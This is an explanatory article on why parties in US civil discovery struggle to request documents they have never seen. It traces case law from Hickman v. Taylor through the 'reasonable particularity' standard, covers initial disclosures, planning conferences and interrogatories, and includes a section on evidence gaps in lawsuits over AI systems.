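# The requesting party's knowledge problem in legal discovery

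## What is discovery, and why does the party asking know too little?

Discovery is the stage of a United States civil lawsuit, before trial, in which each side can compel the other to give information and documents. The requesting party asks for material, and the responding party, which holds it, must answer. In most cases each side plays both roles. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in the federal trial courts. They took effect on September 16, 1938, and were last amended in 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* page. State courts have their own rules, which are often similar to the federal ones.

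A plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove the claim, but the defendant tends to hold much of the evidence. Someone who thinks an employer passed her over for promotion because of her age cannot show it from her own papers. She needs to see how the employer treated the other candidates. The employer, in turn, may want her diary or her messages to colleagues. Before 1938 federal litigants relied mostly on the pleadings, the written statements of claim and defence that open a case, which gave neither side a way to test whether the other had facts to support its assertions. In *Proposed Federal Discovery Rules for Complex Civil Litigation*, Kaminsky (1980) writes that the drafters of the 1938 rules wanted each party to learn its adversary's position, and the evidence for it, before trial. Kaminsky also quotes a 1958 Supreme Court opinion on the hope of making a trial "less a game of blindman's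 buff".

### Hickman v. Taylor

The best-known judicial account of why discovery exists comes from a case about a sunken tug. On February 7, 1943, the *J. M. Taylor* sank while helping to tow a railroad car float across the Delaware River at Philadelphia, and five of its nine crew drowned. The cause was unknown. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm, and one of its lawyers, Fortenbaugh, interviewed the four survivors and took signed statements from them. Hickman, who sued over one of the deaths, sent the owners 39 written questions. In the 38th, he asked whether anyone had taken statements from the crews and, if so, demanded exact copies.

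The owners admitted that the survivors had given statements but refused to reveal what was in them. The trial court held the owners and their lawyer in contempt and ordered them to jail until they complied. An appeals court reversed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947).

Although Hickman lost, the Court took a broad view of discovery. It wrote that proper litigation depends on "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts gathered by both parties", and that a responding party can no longer fend off questions by calling them a "fishing expedition". It also said that discovery serves to narrow the issues in dispute and to find out the facts, "or information as to the existence or whereabouts of facts". That last phrase makes learning what there is to ask for a legitimate purpose of discovery in its own right.

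Hickman lost because he wanted a lawyer's private file and gave no reason for needing it. The survivors had testified at a public hearing, he could interview them himself, and the owners had answered his other questions under oath. The Court left open the possibility of discovery when a lawyer's file contains hidden, essential facts and the other side can show that it needs them. Rule 26 now has a similar exception for a party with a "substantial need" that it cannot meet elsewhere without undue hardship.

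Hickman's lawyer said he wanted to be sure he had overlooked nothing. The Court called that reason insufficient. Justice Jackson, writing separately, said that discovery was hardly meant to let lawyers work "on wits borrowed from the adversary". So a requesting party may demand the facts, but it must work out for itself which ones to demand.

Hickman also argued that a ruling against him would give companies, with their staffs of lawyers and claim agents, a huge advantage over injured individuals. The Court declined to frame the question that way because any party, rich or poor, can use discovery against any other. Jackson added that, contrary to the usual picture, the main opposition to wider discovery had come from plaintiffs' lawyers, because defendants used it to force plaintiffs to reveal their cases early.

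### The tools

Rule 26, which the University of Iowa reproduces in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires each side to make an initial disclosure near the start of the case, without being asked. Each side must name people who have useful information, and must supply documents or describe them "by category and location". But a party only has to disclose what it "may use to support its claims or defenses". It doesn't have to volunteer a memo that would destroy its case, so the other side has to ask for it.

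The other tools all require a party to ask for information. An interrogatory, like Hickman's number 38, is a written question that the other party must answer in writing under oath. A request for production is a written demand for documents. It must describe them with "reasonable particularity", which courts interpret according to the circumstances. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial while a reporter or recorder takes down every word. In an organisational deposition, the lawyer questions a company or agency, which must choose and prepare people to answer for it.

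Rule 26 lets a party use these methods in any order, so it can request a document that a witness mentioned in a deposition. The rule also requires that the information sought be relevant to a claim or defence, not legally privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. One factor in proportionality is the parties' "relative access to relevant information", so a judge can consider that one side holds nearly all of it.

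### The knowledge problem

Apart from initial disclosure, discovery begins with the requesting party saying what it wants without knowing what the responding party holds. This is the knowledge problem. The responding party knows, or can find out, but it generally has no duty to fix a poorly framed request. The Sedona Conference's *Primer on Crafting eDiscovery Requests with “Reasonable Particularity”* (2022), a drafting guide from a legal research institute, cites *Peterson v. Hantman* (2005), in which a federal court in Washington found no error when a responding party had answered misworded requests literally. The requesting party bore the burden of wording them properly.

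How bad the problem is depends on what the requesting party doesn't know. An antitrust case in Hawaii gives examples. Trans-Pacific Airlines accused Hawaiian Airlines and a related company, Inter-Island, of breaking competition laws, and asked them for nineteen categories of documents, some going back to 1929. Judge McLaughlin (1948) had to decide whether Trans-Pacific could have them.

In the mildest case, the requesting party knows that a document exists but not what it says. Trans-Pacific, for example, asked for the contract of April 21, 1947 between Hawaiian and The Farmers' Exchange. It knew the date and the parties but could only allege the terms.

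Often the requesting party knows what kind of document it wants but not which ones exist. The same request also asked for "any and all similar contracts" that either company had made with others since January 1, 1940. Trans-Pacific could describe the contracts it suspected but had no list of them, so it would have had trouble telling whether any were missing from what it received.

A requesting party is worst off when it has never thought of a kind of document. Trans-Pacific asked for stenographers' notes of telephone conversations about itself and Hawaiian's other competitors. A party that thought only of letters, minutes and contracts would not have asked for those notes, and its opponents would have had no reason to mention them.

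A party that cannot foresee every kind of document can try asking by subject instead, for example by requesting all records about a certain accident, whatever their form. This works only if the party knows the subject, so it would miss an internal company test that no outsider has heard of. Requests by subject are also broad, and judges may reject them as too vague or too burdensome.

Hawaiian and Inter-Island argued instead that Trans-Pacific should first use the other discovery tools to find out exactly what it wanted, and then come back with a label for each document. This makes some sense, since an existence question (one about which records exist, where they are and who keeps them) can reveal a kind of document that a party hadn't suspected and can then request. But McLaughlin refused to require it. Trans-Pacific was already deposing the man who was president of both companies, and the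 companies had asked the court to end or limit the deposition. After reading the transcript, the judge remarked that it showed how "a nice theory can be at odds with reality". He allowed nearly all the requests, but limited the one for contracts to special or exclusive ones, as the Farmers' Exchange deal was supposed to be.

The size of the gap also depends on who is asking. The Sedona Conference contrasts an employee who sues an employer with a consumer who sues a company. The employee may know from working there that managers write up candidates on a standard form, what staff call the form, and that frank comments go into a chat channel. A consumer suing over a toaster has no idea whether the manufacturer files reports of fires under "complaints", "returns" or "field incidents", or whether the engineers or the insurers keep them. The Sedona Conference puts competitors in the same weak position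 as consumers, because they too deal with the company rarely and at a distance.

Trans-Pacific was a competitor, yet its list was long and detailed. Regulation seems to be part of the reason. Many of its categories were papers the two companies had filed with public bodies, such as reports, tariffs and agreements filed with the Civil Aeronautics Board, or data sent to the Maritime Commission. An outsider can learn from the law that such papers must exist, but doesn't have that help where no filing is required. Trans-Pacific even dropped one category because it had already got the documents from the Territorial Treasurer.

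### Lawsuits about AI systems

Disputes over AI are a current example of a very wide gap. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, went through litigation over AI and older automated tools and identified seven sources of asymmetry between the companies that build or use such systems and the people who challenge them:

- the model, which a challenger needs in order to test its behaviour directly
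- data, including the material on which the developer trained the model
- documentation of design decisions, which is hard to reconstruct from outside and which companies guard closely
- logs and other traces of how the system behaves in use
- expertise
- compute, the processing power that large tests require
- infrastructure, meaning the software tools that developers have for running and analysing their systems

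Expertise bears most directly on the knowledge problem. Cen and colleagues observe that it affects "whether a party can formulate targeted discovery requests" and whether the party can rebut technical claims that a judge or jury might otherwise accept. They do not measure the effect, but it is hard to see how the observation could be wrong. A lawyer who does not know that developers often save intermediate versions of a model during training will not think to ask for them.

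Two of their examples show different kinds of ignorance. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the news publishers knew they wanted the training data but did not know which of their articles were in it. OpenAI gave the publishers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching it. During the search, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The *Times* said it had put in more than 150 hours by then. The publishers then served requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny, and OpenAI objected that there were nearly 500 million of them. The parties appear to have ended up with a search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues point out that such a search can miss an article that another site has republished under its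 own address or that somebody has paraphrased.

The other example concerns TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to interpret DNA evidence. In 2015 a California appeals court denied a defendant the program's source code, partly on the ground that patents and published articles already explained the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access. The defence there could point to FST, a program built on the same method, whose code a federal judge had ordered disclosed in an earlier prosecution. An audit of that code had found that FST left out weakly informative locations on the DNA, a choice that did not appear in descriptions of the method and later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A defendant who had only the published articles could not have asked for records about that choice. The New Jersey defence learned what to worry about from the earlier case. Such luck seems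 uncommon, since courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which parties fought over TrueAllele's source code.

Cen and colleagues describe the usual result as a Catch-22 in which the requesting party cannot justify its request without information that the other side holds, and the other side need not hand over that information until the request is justified. This is related to the knowledge problem but not identical to it, because a party can know exactly which file it wants and still be unable to prove that it needs it. The California defendant was in roughly that position. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that these problems are not unique to AI, since courts have long dealt with trade secrets, lost evidence and defendants who understand the technology far better than the people suing them. Several of their cases are criminal prosecutions or come from Canada, so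 the US federal civil rules do not apply to them. The cases are better evidence of how the knowledge gap works than of how often it decides an American civil suit.

Their proposed remedy is a three-part test for judges. The judge first compares what each side has under the seven headings, and stops there if the requesting party could already prove its claim or could not prove it even with everything its opponent has. Otherwise the judge weighs the benefit and risk of the requested access against those of a baseline, which is the least access that would let the party reproduce the elements of its claim. The judge then considers any alternatives the responding party offers. A party that does not know what to ask for can at least ask for the baseline, but the judge can weigh further access only if someone has written a request for it.

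## How precisely must a party describe documents it has never seen?

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 governs requests for documents, and its wording on how exactly a party must describe them has changed since 1938. At first, a party needed a court order to get documents from its opponent. It had to show "good cause" and limit itself to "designated documents", but the rule did not define "designated". A party that only suspects a rival's managers wrote to each other about prices cannot designate their letters by date and parties, as it could a contract it had signed.

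An early ruling reported in *Federal Courts* (Wetherbee, 1941) gives an idea of where courts drew the line. Connecticut Importing Company sued Continental Distilling over profits it said it had lost since January 1937. Continental asked for account books from before 1936, copies of five years of tax returns, and copies of every financial statement that Connecticut Importing had given to a bank or credit company over some five years. The court ordered Connecticut Importing to produce the books and the returns, but not the statements, because Continental had not designated particular documents with relevant information in them. Continental could be fairly sure that a company keeps accounts and files a tax return each year, but not how many statements its opponent had given to lenders, or to which ones.

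### "Here it is"

The best-known strict test came two years later in an antitrust case. In *United States v. American Optical Co*, Woolsey (1942) refused the federal government's motions for documents from the defendants. He held that a party must describe each document, not just its category, so precisely that its opponent can go to the files, pick it out without difficulty and say "Here it is".

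Woolsey's main reason was that a judge has to be able to enforce the order. If a party disobeyed, the judge could treat disputed facts as proved, bar the party's evidence, or enter judgment against it. Woolsey thought that with penalties that heavy, both the judge and the party had to be able to tell when the party had complied. He wrote that he had tried to draft an explicit order from the government's motions and found it impossible for most items. He also refused to read Rule 34 as a "writ of visitation and search" that would let a plaintiff look through a defendant's office for whatever it might want.

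Only a party that already knows what is in the files can pass this test. If it merely suspects that a memo exists, it cannot give the author or the date. The government's lawyers in *American Optical* knew much more. Three of them had spent about 120 working days reading at the company's offices and had left with copies of nearly 7,000 pages. A grand jury had then investigated for months. After filing suit in September 1940, the government did not use discovery for fourteen months, and it asked for these documents only once the trial had started. Woolsey called the request "preposterous" and told the government to use a subpoena at trial instead.

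Those facts make the case a poor basis for a rule about parties who have seen nothing. But Woolsey did not limit his test to late or well-informed requests. He wrote that judges should not decide such motions merely case by case, because nobody could appeal the rulings and each trial court in effect made its own law.

### Depositions first, documents afterwards

Others had argued before Hawaiian and Inter-Island that a party should use the other discovery tools before it asks for documents. The argument depends on the strict test. If designating a document means naming it, a party that cannot name documents has to learn about them some other way, such as by questioning witnesses. On this view, the requesting party loses a little time, and the responding party doesn't have to search its files for everything that might fit a loose description.

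Judges in the 1940s found fault with each step.

Duffy (1944), in *Olson Transp. Co. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co*, rejected the premise that a party must name documents to designate them. Four gasoline buyers had sued oil companies over an alleged conspiracy, and the companies requested the buyers' records in ten general paragraphs covering 1933 to 1938. The buyers argued that the companies had to take depositions first. Duffy held that Rule 34 could be used independently, that it could be less cumbersome than depositions and interrogatories, and that "some reasonable degree of particularity" was enough.

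Although the judge accepted a general description, he thought the companies had asked for too much. The buyers dated the conspiracy to 1935 and 1936, so he allowed only those years and one year on either side. He also limited the burden by appointing a special master, an outsider who supervises part of a case for the judge, to oversee the inspection and rule on disputes about relevance.

Rifkind (1946), in *United States v. United States Alkali Export Ass'n, Inc*, rejected another premise, that the other tools could supply a list of documents when Rule 34 could not. He sat in the same New York court as Woolsey had, and he wrote that he was abandoning the practice he had "previously favored". The government wanted documents from eleven defendants in an antitrust case about alkalis. Rifkind reasoned that the requesting party has to start by describing a category of documents, whichever tool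 it uses. A lawyer who sends an interrogatory asking for a list of all letters between two companies about prices has to describe them in the same words as a request for the letters themselves. The list provides names and dates, but the lawyer must already have thought to ask about letters on prices.

This seems to me the best of the replies, though it does not cover every case. 

A lawyer can ask a witness at a deposition what records the sales department keeps, but can't ask that in a document request. Rifkind was right about a party that can already describe the categories of documents it wants, though for other parties, questioning a witness first may be the only way to identify those categories.

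The last premise was that the detour was only a small burden. Wyzanski (1948), in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, wrote that making the government specify each document "would primarily serve dilatory purposes". The government wanted records going back to 1920. Wyzanski found its categories clear enough, and he distinguished the difficulty of identifying documents from "the expense and labor of collecting them". To reduce the expense, he suggested that the government might be content with a random sample of files held outside Massachusetts, and he refused to make the company hand over copies of papers that the government's own patent office held. He also ordered the employees who searched for documents to record their hours, so that the court could know whether the company had complied promptly and fully. This partly addressed Woolsey's worry about compliance without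 a list of named documents.

In the Hawaiian Airlines case later that year, McLaughlin added that a party might use the other tools "perhaps futilely". He thought it unfair to make Trans-Pacific try them first if its categories already satisfied Rule 34. But under his approach, if a party's categories were too vague, the judge would deny the motion and suggest that the party try the other tools before asking again.

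All of these cases concerned antitrust claims, and most involved an alleged conspiracy. Rifkind said that judges should read Rule 34 especially liberally in conspiracy cases. Conspirators have good reason to hide what they write, so an outsider can hardly be expected to know the date and author of each letter. The rulings are less clear authority for other disputes, such as a contract dispute between two companies that have exchanged papers for years.

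### From "designated" to "reasonable particularity"

The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which proposes amendments to the federal rules, had already considered the problem in June 1946. In a passage that McLaughlin quoted from Rifkind's opinion, the committee noted an objection that some trial courts had read "designated" with "undue strictness" and demanded "great and impracticable specificity". But it thought Rule 34 needed no amendment, because the Supreme Court had explained the proper meaning in two older cases about demands for documents.

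The Sedona Conference describes two demands for documents that the Supreme Court allowed. In *Consolidated Rendering Co. v. Vermont* (1908), the demand covered books and papers about dealings with certain named cattle commissioners between January 1904 and October 1906. In *Brown v. United States* (1928), it covered letters and telegrams on eighteen broad topics, including "maintaining prices" and "curtailment of production", over a stated period. The Court held that the demand in *Brown* specified its subjects with "reasonable particularity". It contrasted this demand with the one in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), which gave neither a subject nor a range of dates and which the Court had found too sweeping.

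A party can usually give a subject and a period without having seen any of the documents. To do so, it has to know roughly what happened and when, which it needs to know anyway to bring or defend a claim. Woolsey's test also required it to know how its opponent had recorded those events.

Fourteen years after the committee's remark, Ingraham (1960) still followed Woolsey in *United States v. Nat'l Steel Corp*. The government was challenging a takeover in the market for prefabricated metal buildings and asked for 31 categories of documents. One was every memorandum since 1955 in which National Steel's staff referred to competition between the two builders, Metallic and Stran-Steel. Ingraham conceded that a reasonable person would "perhaps" know what the government wanted, but he denied the motion because he wanted to spare defendants the "time-consuming searching" that loose requests cause.

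Ingraham also admitted that the government would probably send interrogatories asking for a list of documents and then move for the documents on the list. He accepted that detour for the sake of orderly litigation. His ruling suggests that some of the strict decisions rested more on burden than on real doubt about what the government meant. Charles Alan Wright and Arthur Miller, who wrote a leading treatise on federal procedure, also suspected that judges who relied on poor designation often had other reasons, such as cost, confidentiality or a weak showing of "good cause".

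The 1970 amendments settled the argument about categories by letting a party list what it wants "either by individual item or by category", provided that it describes each "with reasonable particularity". They also removed the "good cause" requirement. Another change, reflected in an older text of the rule on a U.S. Courts page, is that a party now serves its request directly on its opponent. The phrase "designated documents" stayed in the part of the rule on scope, but it no longer had the meaning Woolsey gave it.

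### How much precision does a party owe?

Edelstein (1973) gave an early account of the new standard in *Mallinckrodt Chemical Works v. Goldman, Sachs & Co*. Goldman Sachs had sold the public short-term debt issued by the Penn Central railroad, which then sought bankruptcy protection. Some investors sued Dun & Bradstreet, whose subsidiary had rated the debt "prime". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had investigated the collapse, and the investors asked for all the documents that Dun & Bradstreet had given the SEC.

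The firm objected that the request was not specific. Edelstein replied that "reasonable particularity" has no exact definition and depends on the facts of each case. Under a test he took from another treatise, by James Moore, a request is specific enough if a reasonable person would know what the requesting party wants. Dun & Bradstreet plainly knew, since it had already gathered the same documents for the SEC.

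The investors knew from a published SEC staff report that an investigator with greater powers had already selected the documents, so they could request them without knowing what any of them were. Edelstein did not consider the earlier production sufficient by itself, and ordered disclosure only after finding that the documents were relevant to the investors' own claims. Such a request reaches only what the investigator thought to collect.

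Moore's test is about the reader of the request, while Wright and Miller's treatise, which the Sedona Conference quotes, also considers the writer. The treatise describes the standard as relative, "turning on the degree of knowledge" that the requesting party has about the documents. A general description should be enough when the party cannot give a better one and its opponent "will have no difficulty in understanding what is wanted". A party's ignorance does not excuse a request that its opponent cannot understand, and a party that could easily have been more precise may have to be.

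The consumer with the faulty toaster can therefore ask for reports of fires in that model over a given period, whatever the manufacturer calls them. An employee who knows the name of the form on which managers write up staff should use that name in the request. The Sedona Conference would have each provide the detail that a party in that position "should be reasonably expected to know". It also expects lawyers to do some research before writing a request. They can ask their clients which systems an opponent uses, read the opponent's website and marketing material, and look up its filings with government agencies. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer's signature on a request certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry.

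This standard relaxes the demands on someone who suspects that a kind of document exists but cannot label it. It helps much less if the person suspects nothing, since they then have nothing to describe, even vaguely.

### The limits on sweeping requests

Asking for everything rarely works, as Gorsuch (2008) explained for a federal appeals court in *Regan-Touhy v. Walgreen Company*. Ashley Regan-Touhy believed that Kim Whitlock, a pharmacy technician at Walgreen, had looked up her prescriptions and passed on a private diagnosis, which had reached her ex-husband. She sued Walgreen and requested, among other things, Whitlock's personnel file, all communications between Whitlock and the company, all email from Whitlock's work account, and all documents relating "in any way" to herself, Whitlock or the lawsuit.

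The trial judge refused to enforce these requests, and the appeals court agreed. Gorsuch called the last of them a "kitchen sink" request. He wrote that a request must let a person of ordinary intelligence know which documents the party wants, and must let the court determine whether the other side has produced them. The second requirement is close to Woolsey's concern in 1942, but a party can now meet it with a clearly defined category of documents.

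He also indicated that a narrower request might have worked. Regan-Touhy said she wanted to know whether Walgreen had disciplined Whitlock over the leak. If she had asked only for documents about disciplinary action after she filed suit, the court would have faced "a very different question". But the trial judge had no duty to rewrite her requests. On appeal she tried to narrow two other requests, asking for one recent computer manual instead of every manual, and for one person who understood the system instead of everyone who had worked on it. It was too late, because she had not offered those limits to the trial judge.

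Her fairly precise request for the logs of who had opened her records also failed. Walgreen produced transaction logs, and an employee swore that the relevant systems did not record who had merely viewed an account. The trial judge accepted that. Her remaining evidence was mostly hearsay, and her ex-husband had by then testified that he had heard the news from someone else and invented the story about Walgreen. She lost without a trial. Nothing in the opinion establishes that narrower requests would have turned up anything useful.

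Lawyers can also face consequences for asking too broadly. In *Effyis, Inc. v. Kelly* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered 98 requests that all began with "any and all" and had no time limit. The definition of "document" ran to more than a page. One request covered everything that reflected or related to any meeting between the defendant, Darren Kelly, and the plaintiffs or their employees or agents. The court thought answering it would require an extreme "subjective guessing game".

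The court found a violation of Rule 26(g), not Rule 34, and held that this required a sanction. The plaintiffs wanted $70,000 from Kelly's side. The court awarded $6,000, its estimate of what a timely motion to block the requests would have cost them. They never filed one and complained only after winning the case. Kelly would have had difficulty pleading ignorance about the meetings, because he had attended them and could have supplied at least some names or dates. The court did not make that point, but it counts against him under a relative standard.

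The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan still takes this approach. In 2025 it cited *Effyis* in a decision that again condemned "any and all" requests, and a magistrate judge's page on its website repeated the standard in August 2026. But judges do not always treat a broad request as the main problem. In *Waskul et al v. Washtenaw County Community Mental Health et al* (2021), from the same district, the judge found the plaintiffs' requests too broad but blamed the responding side more, for its poor grasp of electronic discovery. The judge also credited the plaintiffs' lawyer with trying to work out a sensible search process.

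A request for "any and all" documents can be acceptable, depending on how much material it covers and how private that material is. The Sedona Conference cites a 2020 decision that accepted the words in requests about events that had lasted a couple of hours and involved a single state agency. In another case, a court accepted a request for documents that "refer or relate to" a plaintiff's allegedly forced retirement, because it saw "no mystery" about what he wanted. In 2019, a court thought six months was too long a period for a request for all of a plaintiff's Facebook posts about her activities or mental state.

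### The trade-off

A requesting party can lose out by asking too narrowly or too broadly. The request that Gorsuch suggested to Regan-Touhy, for disciplinary documents, risked being too narrow. Suppose that Walgreen had looked into the leak, found that someone had seen the records, and decided not to discipline anyone. She would have needed the emails from that inquiry, but the request would not have covered them. She would have done better to ask for documents about any inquiry into who had seen her prescription records, from the date of her first complaint. That wording specifies a subject and a period without requiring her to guess what the company did or what kind of documents it produced, though she would still have to suspect that there had been an inquiry.

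Court opinions can't show how often narrow requests fail in this way. A document that nobody requested seldom comes to light, so it rarely leads to a court dispute. Overbroad requests produce many objections, motions and rulings, so a lawyer who reads only the cases may conclude that breadth is the greater risk.

The responding party may object to a broad request, and the judge may refuse to enforce it. The judge may instead rewrite it, but the Sedona Conference warns that the narrower version "may or may not include pertinent documents" that the requesting party needs. Judges more often look for a practical solution, such as ordering the parties to discuss the request, than punish the lawyer who wrote it.

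The responding party may also produce too many documents. The Sedona Conference calls this a "document dump", and it leaves the requesting party with the cost of reading everything. Rule 34 offers some protection by requiring a party to produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or to organise and label them to match the request, according to guidance for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. This prevents a party from shuffling its files before handing them over, but does not reduce the number of documents.

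Judges can also limit the number of requests. The federal rules restrict interrogatories but set no general limit on requests for documents. Tiara Yachts, which was suing the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan over alleged overpayments, served 63 document requests in August 2025. According to the insurer's *Defendants Response re Notice of Appeal* (2025), two of these sought every complaint about overpayments since 1984 and all related documents, although Tiara's contract began in 2006. The court limited each side to 30 requests of its choice, and Tiara objected.

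A cap like this reduces the burden on the responding party, but it is hard on a requesting party that does not know which documents exist. That party would like to guess with many narrow requests. A limit of 30 gives it an incentive to make each request broad, and courts have ruled against broad requests.

A requesting party can partly avoid the problem by asking for documents "sufficient to show" a fact, such as how a company organised the department that designed a product. The company then doesn't have to find every paper on the subject. The Sedona Conference recommends these requests for basic facts that nobody disputes. They are a poor way to find damaging documents, because the responding party chooses what to send. The Sedona Conference says that the selection should be "unbiased and representative", but a requesting party that hasn't seen the rest of the files has trouble checking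 this.

The Sedona Conference still accepts the phrase "any and all" in requests for documents at the heart of a case, such as communications between competitors about prices in an antitrust suit, where the full extent of the correspondence may itself be evidence of a conspiracy. It also accepts the phrase when the number of documents is small and knowable, as with surveillance footage of a fall in a shop. When a request is too broad, the Conference asks judges to consider how far a lack of information kept the requesting party from writing a narrower one.

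## What can written questions and early conferences reveal?

A party can write narrower requests if it first learns how its opponent keeps records. The easiest way to start is to read the opponent's initial disclosure, normally due within 14 days after the lawyers' first planning conference. The disclosure must identify the witnesses and documents that the opponent may use in its own case, calculate any damages the opponent claims, and give access to the documents behind that calculation and to any insurance policy that may cover the judgment. *Rule 26*, a page from the electronic-discovery organisation EDRM, reprints the full rule and its drafters' notes.

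A party makes its disclosures from the information it reasonably has at the time. It can't withhold them because its investigation is unfinished or because the other side's disclosures are late.

Suppose the toaster manufacturer lists "safety test results, engineering department, Ohio". The consumer would then know that somebody tested the toaster and who keeps the results. But the manufacturer can leave out a test in which the toaster caught fire, and the engineer who ran it, if it doesn't plan to use them in its defence. It can also leave out anything it would use only to attack a witness's credibility.

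The usual penalty for an incomplete disclosure does little to correct this. Under Rule 37(c), a party generally cannot use evidence it failed to disclose, so the manufacturer loses nothing under that rule by keeping quiet about a test it never wanted a jury to see.

Some cases have no initial disclosure. A prisoner who sues without a lawyer neither gives nor receives it, and has few other ways to find out what records a prison keeps. State rules can require more. Michigan Courts (2019) adopted a rule that also requires each party to state its legal theories and the factual basis of its claims and defences. This helps an opponent predict which subjects will matter, but the rule's document requirement still covers only documents the party may use to support its case.

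### The planning conference

Rule 26(f) requires the lawyers to confer early in the case, and a party generally can't begin formal discovery until they have. They then send the judge a plan covering the subjects that need discovery, whether to proceed in phases, and any problems with preserving or producing electronic records.

A party that knows little can use the conference to ask about data systems. The lawyer for the employee who missed a promotion could ask which program managers use to rate candidates, whether they discuss candidates by chat, and what happens to the accounts of managers who leave. She should also ask how long the chat program keeps messages, because if it deletes them after 90 days, the evidence could be gone before she gets a formal answer.

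The committee that drafts the federal rules observed in its 2015 note, which EDRM reprints, that a requesting party may know little about the burden of answering, and a responding party may know little about why the information matters. The committee expected the conference to help each side learn what it was missing.

Talking to the other side is also cheap. *Deconstructing "Discovery About Discovery"* (Shaffer, 2018), an article by a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, quotes another judge who recommended asking to talk to the other side's "IT person for two hours", on or off the record. That judge regarded formal questions about where information is as a fallback for when the other side is stonewalling. The article also describes *Cannata v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2011), in which the plaintiffs proposed an organisational deposition about the company's computer systems. The court directed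 the company to give them certain categories of information about its electronic records to streamline discovery.

How much a party learns this way depends on the other side's goodwill. In 2014 a federal court in Ohio said that lawyers must be "transparent about what information exists, how it is maintained" and how they can retrieve it. But the rules are weaker. *The 2015 Civil Rules Package as Transmitted to Congress* (Allman, 2015) reports that the committee seriously considered adding to Rule 1 that parties "should cooperate", but declined, partly because of a worry that the words would give parties another thing to accuse each other of.

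The opposing lawyer may also not know the answers yet. Allman notes the committee's comment that lawyers may need extra time to work with the people who have the information. The same amendments nonetheless cut the maximum time judges have to issue a scheduling order from 120 to 90 days after service on a defendant.

Another weakness is that nobody speaks under oath at the conference. Rule 26(e) requires a party to correct its initial disclosures and formal responses, but not what its lawyers say in conversation. A careful lawyer therefore writes down what the other side said and repeats the important questions as interrogatories.

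Since December 2015, a party has also been able to deliver requests for production before the conference, once more than 21 days have passed since the other side received the summons and complaint. The rule treats these requests as served at the conference, and the responding party has 30 days from then to respond. The committee wanted to give the lawyers something specific to discuss and thought the discussion might lead to changes in the requests.

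A draft request can expose a wrong guess about vocabulary before the guess does any harm. If the consumer's draft asks for "complaints", the manufacturer's lawyer may mention that the company calls them something else. But the lawyer may instead say nothing and later answer the request literally, as the responding party did in *Peterson v. Hantman*.

### Interrogatories

In the tugboat case, Hickman's 38th question did not obtain copies of the survivors' statements, but it did get the owners to admit that the survivors had given them. Interrogatories are well suited to finding out whether such documents exist because the answers have legal force. EDRM's *Rule 33* gives the current text of the federal rule on interrogatories.

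A party may ask another party up to 25 written questions, "including all discrete subparts", unless the parties agree to more or the judge allows it. Courts disagree about what counts as a subpart. IADC's *Advanced Topics in Written Civil Discovery*, a guide from an association of defence lawyers, reports that a slight majority of courts seem to ask whether the extra clause is logically and factually related to the main question. Under that test, a question asking for the name, keeper and location of each complaints database should count once, but a question about both complaints databases and promotion forms would probably count twice.

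Parties may also dispute how to count the questions. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the plaintiffs argued that every subpart counted toward the limit, and the two sides disputed whether several defendants shared one limit. The court ordered the plaintiffs to answer eleven of the questions. Other courts set higher limits. D.C. Courts' *Rule 33. Interrogatories to Parties* allows 40 questions, and a state rule published by the Minnesota Legislature allows 50. Allman reports that the 2015 package originally included lower federal limits on several discovery tools, which corporations generally supported and representatives of individual claimants opposed. The committee dropped the lower limits.

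A company answers written questions through an officer or agent, who must give "the information available" to the company. When asked whether certain records exist, that person can't rely on not knowing personally. An officer who has never opened the complaints database, for example, has to ask the people who run it.

The company must answer each question separately and fully, in writing and under oath, within 30 days, and the person who answers must sign. The company must state any objection specifically, and it ordinarily loses any it doesn't raise in time.

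The company may point to its business records instead of writing an answer if searching them would be about as much work for either side. It might do this when asked how many toaster fires customers reported each year. It must identify the records in enough detail for the other party to find them as readily as it could itself, and must let that party examine and copy them. Pointing to a warehouse isn't enough, because an outsider can't find things there as easily as the staff can. A consumer might gain more from the records than from a bare number, because the consumer also learns which records the company uses to count fires.

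Rule 26(e) requires the company to correct an answer if it learns that the answer is materially incomplete or wrong, unless the other side has already learned the new information through discovery or in writing. If the company swears that it has no log of fires and finds one six months later, it has to correct its answer. A party that asks early whether a record exists benefits from this duty for the rest of the case.

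### Three existence questions and their evasions

The consumer with the toaster might ask:

"Identify every database, file or log in which the company has recorded fire, smoke or overheating in this model since 2020. For each, give its name, the department that keeps it and the period it covers."

A manufacturer that wants to say little might reply that it receives customer complaints in the ordinary course of business and will produce relevant documents. It has named no records, and it has replaced the consumer's phrase with "customer complaints", which leaves out reports from insurers and engineers. The consumer should follow up with a question that the manufacturer must answer yes or no under oath: "Apart from complaints by customers, does the company hold any report of fire, smoke or overheating from a retailer, an insurer, a public body or its own staff? If so, where?"

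To learn what managers wrote about the candidates, the passed-over employee might ask the company to identify every form, score sheet or set of notes they completed, and who has each one. A typical evasive answer would be that the company "is not aware of any standard form." That answer ignores everything except standard forms and doesn't show that anyone checked. She can close both gaps by asking the company to name everyone who took part in the decision and to state whether each of them wrote anything about any candidate, in any medium, and where it is now. The company can hardly answer that without asking those people.

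A plaintiff like Regan-Touhy, who suspects that a pharmacy employee leaked her diagnosis, could ask whether the company investigated who had opened her records and what documents the investigators created. The company might reply that it conducted no formal investigation, even if a manager questioned the employee and emailed a colleague about it. A follow-up question could avoid this by describing the conduct without the word "investigate": "After the plaintiff complained, did anyone question an employee about her records, check a log or write to a colleague about the complaint? If so, who, and what documents resulted?"

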